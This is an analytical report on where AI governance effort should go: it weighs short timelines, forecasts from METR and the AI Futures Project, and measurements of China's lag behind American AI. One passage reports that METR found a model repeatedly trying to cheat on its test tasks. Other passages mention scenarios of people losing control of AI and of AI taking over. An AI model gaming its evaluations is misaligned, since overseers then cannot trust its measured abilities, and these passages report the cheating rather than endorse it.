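# Short AI timelines, the lag of trailing states, and the case for concentrating governance effort on the United States and China

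## The argument and the terms it uses

AI governance is the work of shaping how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, company policies, technical standards and agreements between states. Few people do this work and funding is scarce, so a foundation, a government with a small AI team or a researcher choosing a job has to decide where to focus. They could concentrate on the United States and China, or direct some of their effort to the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil.

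A common view is that nearly all AI governance effort should go to the United States and China, because companies there build the most capable AI. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that something close to this is conventional wisdom. The community that funds work on extreme risks from AI has discussed where to focus for some time. MichaelA (2022), a forum contributor, gathered writing on one version of the question in *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'*. According to *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, the arguments on either side have already affected careers and funding decisions.

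The usual case for concentrating governance effort on the United States and China is that if AI powerful enough to remake the world comes within a few years, the countries that are behind today will still be behind when it comes, and the important decisions will have been made before they catch up.

### Terms

Holden Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Readers kept underestimating how large a change that meant, so his colleague Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. The industrial revolution moved those measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. People who talk about a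 "fourth industrial revolution" typically mean something much smaller. In this report, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Many writers on the subject use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be broader than either. The difference matters because an argument that holds for superintelligence may fail for a weaker system that still transforms the economy.

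A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. "Short" means within about five years and "long" means ten years or more. Strictly, a timeline spreads probability over many years, so a person with short timelines puts much of that probability on the next five.

A frontier state is one whose developers build models at or within months of the best in the world. In 2026 the frontier states are the United States and China, and every other state is a trailing state. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They use "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that has significant influence on how people deploy and regulate AI but has no frontier developer of its own. They count a developer as frontier if it has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model,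 the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, and they assign it to the jurisdiction where it is headquartered. As of 30 July 2026, they placed France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below that threshold.

That test is easy to apply, but it fits China poorly. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2025, took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, though it labels the estimate speculative. A definition based on the number of months behind the best model avoids this problem.

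A follower is any developer or state behind the leader, so China is both a follower and a frontier state. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. If the best Chinese model this December can do what the best American model could do last May, the calendar lag is seven months, which is Epoch AI's average for China since 2023.

### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

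1. Transformative AI will arrive soon.
2. Trailing states are behind by a lag that they cannot close before then.
3. Whoever arrives first settles the outcome before the others arrive.
4. Governance effort should go to the places that settle the outcome.

The argument's conclusion is that governance effort should go to American and Chinese actors, including companies as well as governments. "The outcome" covers whether anyone controls the most powerful systems, who does, and on what terms everyone else lives with them.

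Most people who hold this view state only parts of it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* includes strong versions of premises 2 and 3. In its model, access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines what happens between states. Once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, so the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. On this model, middle powers have little chance of competing. The forecast depends on AI becoming able to automate AI research. If progress levels off before then, no single factor dominates and the future is harder to predict.

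The first three premises are forecasts and the fourth is a judgement about how to use effort, so someone can accept all the forecasts and still reject the conclusion.

### The timing condition

Premises 2 and 3 both concern time, and a little algebra shows how they fit together. Suppose the leader reaches transformative AI at date T. A follower reaches it at T + L, where L is the follower's lag. The first arrival does not settle everything on the day it happens, since the leader still has to turn the new capability into further research, factories, weapons or bargains with other states. Let W be the decision period, the time between the first arrival and the point after which later arrivals cannot change the outcome. The outcome becomes fixed at T + W, and the follower has a part in settling it, as an owner of transformative AI, only if

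L < W.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised an earlier version of this comparison from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It compares the gap between rival projects with the speed of takeoff, meaning how fast AI improves once it nears human ability. In the historical examples, leading projects were ahead by a few months to a few years, which is longer than a takeoff lasting weeks but shorter than one lasting decades.

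If the decision period W is 12 months, a follower 7 months behind the leader, which is China's average lag, arrives 5 months before the outcome is fixed. A follower 36 months behind (a figure chosen for illustration) arrives two years after the outcome is fixed. The argument therefore covers China as well as the United States, but not a country with a three-year lag.

The conclusion depends on the length of the decision period, W. If W is 6 months, the 7-month follower is excluded too, and the same reasoning would direct all the effort to the United States. If W is 48 months, the 36-month follower is included again. The case for exactly two states therefore requires W to be longer than China's lag and shorter than every other state's, which on these numbers means between 7 and 36 months. Nobody has measured W, and the lag, L, is also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for China since 2023 is 4 to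 14 months, and a lag of 14 months would exclude China if W were 12 months.

Today's figures also don't give L directly, because they measure a calendar lag, which looks backwards, while L is a delay that begins at T, in the future. A follower whose model matches the leader's model of seven months ago may need much longer than seven months to reach the leader's present level if the next step takes chips it cannot buy, or less if the leader has published the method. The time the follower will need is its forward lag. L is the forward lag at T, and the calendar lag is only evidence about it.

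### What short timelines add

The condition L < W does not include T. A follower with a lag of 7 months arrives 7 months after the leader, whether the leader arrives in 2028 or 2045, and the same is true of a lag of 36 months. Short timelines alone therefore prove nothing about followers. The argument that only two countries matter because AI is coming soon leaves out premises 2 and 3.

Timelines matter because L can change before T. Suppose a trailing state is 36 months behind today and closes the gap by 3 months every year. If the leader arrives in three years, L is 27 months and the state is still far outside a 12-month decision period. If the leader arrives in ten years, L is 6 months and the state is inside it. Short timelines leave L no time to shrink. (They also leave it no time to grow. A country that is losing ground gains nothing from a later date.)

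Governance work also takes time to have an effect. The European Union finalised its AI Act in 2024 after years of negotiation, and Schwab and colleagues recount Leicht's complaint that repeated delays have since held up its implementation. A programme that needs eight years to produce results is of little use if T is four years away. But this is a reason to avoid slow work anywhere, including in Washington and Beijing. It counts against work in trailing states in particular only to the extent that their most promising means of influence, such as treaties and international standards, are slow.

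The other quantities may depend on T too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* says that a late arrival would probably bring a slower takeoff once AI automates AI research, which would lengthen W. It also raises the possibility that leading AI development will have moved to China by then, in which case China would be the leader in the formula.

### Building a model and having one

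"Arrives" can mean two things here. A state can build a frontier model, meaning a developer under its jurisdiction trains one, or it can have one, meaning its companies, ministries and army can use a model that someone else trained. The lags for building and having a model can differ by years.

A state can have a model without building it. Usually it pays for access over the internet, but it can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run on their own machines. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. A government that has never trained a large model can therefore have one close to the frontier if it has enough chips to run it. A great many states pass in the worked example when L = 4.

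Whether they should pass depends on what it takes to settle the outcome, and having access to a model is weaker than building one in two respects. First, the supplier can cut off access. As Leicht points out in his AI Frontiers commentary, middle powers don't control the computing power, the model weights or the services that provide access to the models, so their access depends on the foreign and trade policies of the great powers. Open weights reduce this risk because nobody can recall a file that a state has already downloaded, but the developer may decline to release the next model's weights. Second, a state without a frontier developer has less authority over the models it uses. As Schwab and colleagues put it, such a state must govern models from companies it cannot license or tax. It also cannot regulate the training that determines what a model can do.

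Advice to trailing states divides along the same line. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends bargaining for access on the same commercial terms as American companies, rather than developing frontier models. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests either trading specialised national strengths for guaranteed long-term access or deliberately aligning with one of the two powers. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that the contest middle powers can win is adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Others support building frontier models. Tom Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, reports his estimate that a group of allied democracies could do so for about $500 billion over four years.

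Premise 2 is much easier to defend if it is about building advanced AI rather than having it. Anyone defending the whole argument must then read premise 3 the same way, as the claim that only the states that build advanced AI, and not those that merely use it, determine the outcome.

### Where the objections land

The simplest objection is that transformative AI is a decade or more away, or that progress will level off first. This contradicts premise 1 and weakens premise 2, because trailing states would have more time to catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a camp that goes further and treats AI as a standard technological race, in which countries try to stay competitive for fairly ordinary economic and strategic reasons. This view also contradicts premise 3, because such a race has no finish line.

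Those who think followers can catch up cheaply dispute Premise 2. Followers might do so by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), stealing the weights, finding more efficient algorithms or building on open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether Chinese and open-model companies can catch up despite a large spending gap. In 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Trailing states are even further behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the 2026 capital spending of five American technology companies at more than $700 billion, a level that no coalition of middle powers could realistically approach.

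Premise 3 faces several objections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI balance of power* says the middle powers hope that spreading AI through an economy will matter as much as inventing it. Superintelligence might also develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows for this possibility, though it warns that a decisive advantage could put one state above all the others. Paul Christiano, in a guest passage in Grace's post, made the more general argument that new technologies usually spread, so anyone who expects AI to give a small group control has to explain why AI is unusual. Finally, the leader might not win. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* lists two other outcomes, in which people lose control of the AI or a lagging power attacks before the leader succeeds.

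Some critics of premise 4 accept much of the rest of the argument. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, agrees that only two great powers are developing advanced AI and thinks attempts to steer them from outside are failing. He still wants more safety work in middle powers because criminals may use AI against their rich and poorly defended populations early, their governments cannot tax the foreign companies that displace their workers, and conflicts among them could upset relations between Washington and Beijing. Some also hold important positions in the chip supply chain, which gives them leverage over the outcome without a model of their own, even if L < W does not hold.

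Another objection to premise 4 is that governance effort may achieve little in Washington and Beijing. In a 2026 report, Chatham House judges that competition between the United States and China has stalled discussions on global AI governance, and that neither country can currently accept an enforceable agreement. If this is right, an extra grant or researcher may make the least difference in the two countries that determine the outcome.

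## How soon transformative AI may arrive

Forecasts published in 2026 put very powerful AI anywhere between next year and the second half of the century. Forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, and they also use similar names for different events. The wording alone can move a date by decades. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 expert survey in which the median date was 2047 for AI that could do all tasks and 2116 for AI that could fully automate all occupations.

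Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its forecasts use several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

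None of these is quite transformative AI. An Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company while the economy outside it stayed much the same. TED-AI could transform the economy, but only once people deploy it.

### From a trend to a date

The best-known trend in this debate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

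p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that H measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

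The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

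To turn the trend into a date, choose a starting horizon H₀, a target horizon and a doubling time d. The wait is

d × log₂(target / H₀).

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. To reach a target of one working year (2,000 hours), the horizon has to grow 167-fold, or about 7.4 doublings.

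| Doubling time | Period behind it | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | February 2030 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | October 2028 |
| 89 days | since 2024 | December 2027 |

Errors in the starting point change the forecast date fairly little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at 131 days per doubling, that would move the date by only five months.

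Other measurement problems are larger. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. None of its tasks at that point took more than 30 hours (METR 2026), so a 2,000-hour horizon lies far outside the range of the data. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. R&D World reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The difference between the lowest and highest figures shifts the extrapolation above by about 20 months. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

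In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is equally hard at every length. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier gains between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which could have made the trend since 2023 look too fast. But growth didn't slow afterwards. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 100 days.

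The most serious problem is that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite value would. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the parameter for this in the AI Futures Project's model can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and gives a date of around 2032 for 99% automation.

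For these reasons the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, put the uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the Automated Coder in spring 2028. An uplift target is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but current uplift is harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in April, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

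### AI doing AI research

If AI takes over part of AI research, the trend may speed up, and the leader's advantage may also grow. Several measurements from 2026 are relevant to the possible speedup.

Anthropic has shared a graph of the percentage of its research and development tasks at each level of automation over time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extrapolate the graph and project a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027, ignoring any speed-up from the automation itself. They get mid-2028 when they extrapolate self-reported productivity gains, though they warn that such reports may be too optimistic. The share of tasks automated is a poor guide to how much research speeds up. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest one task after another at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.33 times as fast. But AI also helps with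 work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger.

METR tried to measure the speed directly by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Since October 2025, the company's combined benchmark score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but called this very uncertain. If both figures are right, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

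METR concluded that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes that the cause is instead the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. If he is right, more of the acceleration came from money and less from AI.

Research also takes what forecasters call research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. In August the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable results. P-Zero had not yet published the evaluation, but the results led two of the project's forecasters to expect faster progress in research taste. One of them also took the results as a sign that human-level coding is nearer.

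In its original study of time horizons, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. It later found that their performance drops substantially when scoring covers the overall quality of their work and not only what a program can check.

METR's November update provides similar evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much recent progress, works best where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to show.

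The good result on research taste therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the poor results on open-ended work, because P-Zero used tasks with checkable results, while no program can tell whether a new evaluation is useful. AI companies have plenty of both kinds of work, and nobody has established how much progress a company could make by automating only the work that a program can score.

Even full automation of AI research might not bring transformative AI immediately. Tadepalli argues that METR's study concerns only that automation, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from other fields, which takes time to collect however good the researchers are.

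### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think that people and organisations, which change more slowly than models, will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence, and describe a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

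If they are right, a model could pass every test of ability years before it changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Even with a better model, a hospital or a court still has to change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. But this delay should be shortest in AI companies, which adopt their own tools first and have strong reasons to reorganise around them. It may also be short in armed forces and intelligence agencies, where a few users could affect the balance of power before most firms had changed anything. The objection is therefore stronger against a rapid economic transformation than against a rapid shift in power, and either would meet this report's definition of transformative AI.

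### What forecasters expect

On 10 November the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in response to METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The runs of their full model that match METR's estimate of the acceleration give a median of February 2027.

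These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. They also rely heavily on a single study. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Such a surprising result is a reason to expect faster progress but also to trust the model less, and the group has not settled on an explanation for it. The group's dates also move a good deal. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

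The August forecasts show more of the uncertainty about timing. Kokotajlo gave about half the weight in his forecast to the coding uplift method. According to percentiles quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, that method gives a 10% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by April 2027, 50% by November 2028 and 90% by September 2036. The distribution stretches much further after the median than before it because many obstacles could delay progress, while the milestone can't arrive before today. Brendan Halstead, another member of the project, put 60% on an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His model had given 70% and nearly 90%, and he lowered both figures partly to account for factors the model leaves out.

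Others have also moved towards early dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects reactions to METR's study and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

The median forecast for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus was later. On 4 September it stood at February 2033, according to another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog. The Metaculus question usually cited for AGI also requires physical skills, such as assembling a model car, so its date would be expected to be later than one for TED-AI. The forecast also predates METR's study by two months.

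The latest dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100,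 with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

The panel's forecast has been too slow on at least one question that is easy to check. Its median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Cotra made a similar mistake in January, when her median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. These misses suggest giving the panel's long-range dates less weight than its size and expertise would otherwise justify. They don't prove those dates wrong, because the panel's definition of AGI requires mastering every desk occupation, not only software.

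The panel also estimated how transformative AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10. Their other answers imply only a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), so some of them seem to expect AI to transform the world before it can do every desk job.

### The chance of a late arrival

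The chance that trailing states have time to catch up depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive later. The published percentiles allow rough estimates of the probability that it arrives after 2032 and after 2037. The figures just under 30% come from drawing a straight line between two published points, and the panel's figures are lower bounds taken from its answers for 2039 and 2040.

| Forecast | Event | After 2032 | After 2037 |
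|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, August (AI Futures Project) | Automated Coder | 28% | under 20% |
| Kokotajlo's uplift method, August (AI Futures Project) | Superhuman AI Researcher | 29% | under 10% |
| Metaculus, September | AGI | about 50% | – |
| Expert panel, spring (Forecasting Research Institute) | Impact at least as large as agriculture's | over 65% | over 65% |
| Expert panel, spring (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI | over 80% | over 80% |

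Giving the AI Futures Project's August figures three-quarters of the weight and the panel's a quarter yields about a 40% chance that transformative AI will not arrive by the end of 2032 and about a 25% chance that it will not arrive by the end of 2037. Both figures include the chance that it never arrives. The weights are a judgement based on two considerations. The panel has predicted slower progress than occurred on the questions that have resolved, but it considers the whole economy, while the AI Futures Project's milestones can be reached within a single company. METR's study and the November revisions are reasons to lower these probabilities. The possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures Project leaves out, and the time between automating AI research and transforming anything else are reasons to raise them. Premise 1 is therefore more likely true than false.

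## How far China is behind the United States

The argument for concentrating on two states instead of one depends on how far China is behind. Researchers estimate the lag by combining many tests into one score for each model, plotting the scores against release dates, and finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. For one Chinese model released in spring 2026, changing the choice of tests moved the estimate from about two months to about eight.

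### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models soon solve nearly all of it and their scores bunch together near 100%. Item response theory, a statistical method from psychological testing, gets round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. As CAISI (2026) explains in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

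p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best predict all the successes and failures it has recorded.

Epoch AI does something similar with whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assigns each benchmark a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The models don't all have to take the same tests.

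CAISI measures ability in points, with every 400 points representing a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a 460-point difference that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, and about 60% of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves 10% of the time.

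A gap in points can be converted into months by finding when American models first reached the best Chinese score. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. American models had passed that level between late March, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0, and mid-April, when OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. China was therefore three to four months behind. Over the rest of the year Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek each released a new flagship, but all three scored between 144.6 and 145.3, so by December the same calculation gave a lag of about eight months.

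A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops all at once. Two analysts who measure it a month apart can disagree for that reason alone. The scores are also imprecise, with Epoch AI's 90% interval for a typical model running about three points either way. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points are equal to about two and a half months of progress.

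### Calendar lag and forward lag

Suppose the best American model is G points ahead of the best Chinese one. American scores rise by *a* points a year and Chinese scores by *b*. Then, in years,

calendar lag = G / a and forward lag = G / b.

The calendar lag depends on how fast American scores rise and the forward lag on how fast Chinese scores rise, so the two lags are equal only if both countries' scores rise at the same rate. If American scores rise 25% faster than Chinese ones, the forward lag is 25% longer than the calendar lag.

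By this formula, the calendar lag can also fall when nobody is catching up. With a gap of 8 points and American progress of 14 points a year, the lag is seven months. If American progress speeds up to 24 points a year and the gap stays at 8 points, the lag falls to four months. Something like this may have happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, so a lag of seven months now covers about twice as much ability as it once did. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models have been 8 points behind on average, and that their average lag in 2026 has been only four months, which works out to 24 points of progress a year.

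The timing condition, L < W, requires measuring the gap in months. But what the leader could do to a rival on any given day depends more on the difference in ability at that moment, which is measured in points.

### What Epoch AI and CAISI have measured

The seven-month average lag for China and the range of 4 to 14 months come from the ECI, the longest consistent series available. Every model at the ECI's frontier since 2023 has been American.

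In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model to date (CAISI, 2025). The model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5 on competition mathematics, but it did worse than GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, both months older, on tasks that required acting over many steps. For instance, it solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 74%.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models and gave equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap varied widely between tests. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 96% and GPT-5.5 98%. On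 PortBench, which tests how well models rewrite software in a different programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) evaluated a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. Overall, the model matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

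CAISI changed its tests between May and July, so its estimates of an eight-month lag and then a six-month lag are not directly comparable. The July assessment leaves out abstract reasoning, which made up a fifth of the total in May and on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly (46%, against 79% for GPT-5.5). On PortBench, which appears in both evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

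Outsiders can't inspect all the tests behind CAISI's figures. PortBench is private, and as of May CAISI had promised a full description but not published one. The abstract reasoning test was semi-private, so only a few outside parties had seen the questions. These were two of the nine benchmarks CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and they would have made up about 30% of the total if CAISI had weighted the nine equally within each domain. As an American government agency, CAISI also has an interest in the result. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and no developer can train a model on questions it has never seen. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which results to publish. A fixed set of tests that includes some private ones is a better guide than a selected set of public ones, even if readers have to take the private ones partly on trust.

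### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three American models had come out within the previous seven weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that the US lead was gone. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

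A pseudonymous commentator, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated the lag in several ways.

| What is measured | Estimate in months | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Calendar lag on the ECI | 5.3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Forward lag to Mythos Preview, at Moonshot's rate of progress | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Forward lag to Mythos Preview, at Z.ai's rate of progress | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |
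| Forward lag to Mythos Preview, at the rate of the Chinese frontier | 11 | 8.7–14.4 |

The ranges for the calendar lags come from the release dates of the American models that scored just above and just below K3. On the ECI, these were GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March, and GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February. The ranges for the forward lags are 90% intervals around the trend lines.

The two calendar lags differ because the scales contain different tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, averages a fixed list of benchmarks using weights it chose. In July, agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 was good at, made up 58% of the total. The ECI covers a wider range, including research-level mathematics, where K3 was weak. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a ranking of web page design but scored only about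 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where some American models score close to 90%. K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath as a whole.

The ECI figure is uncertain because scaling01 calculated K3's score from early results. The estimate was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At the top of that interval, the calendar lag would be about three months instead of five, which is still twice the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

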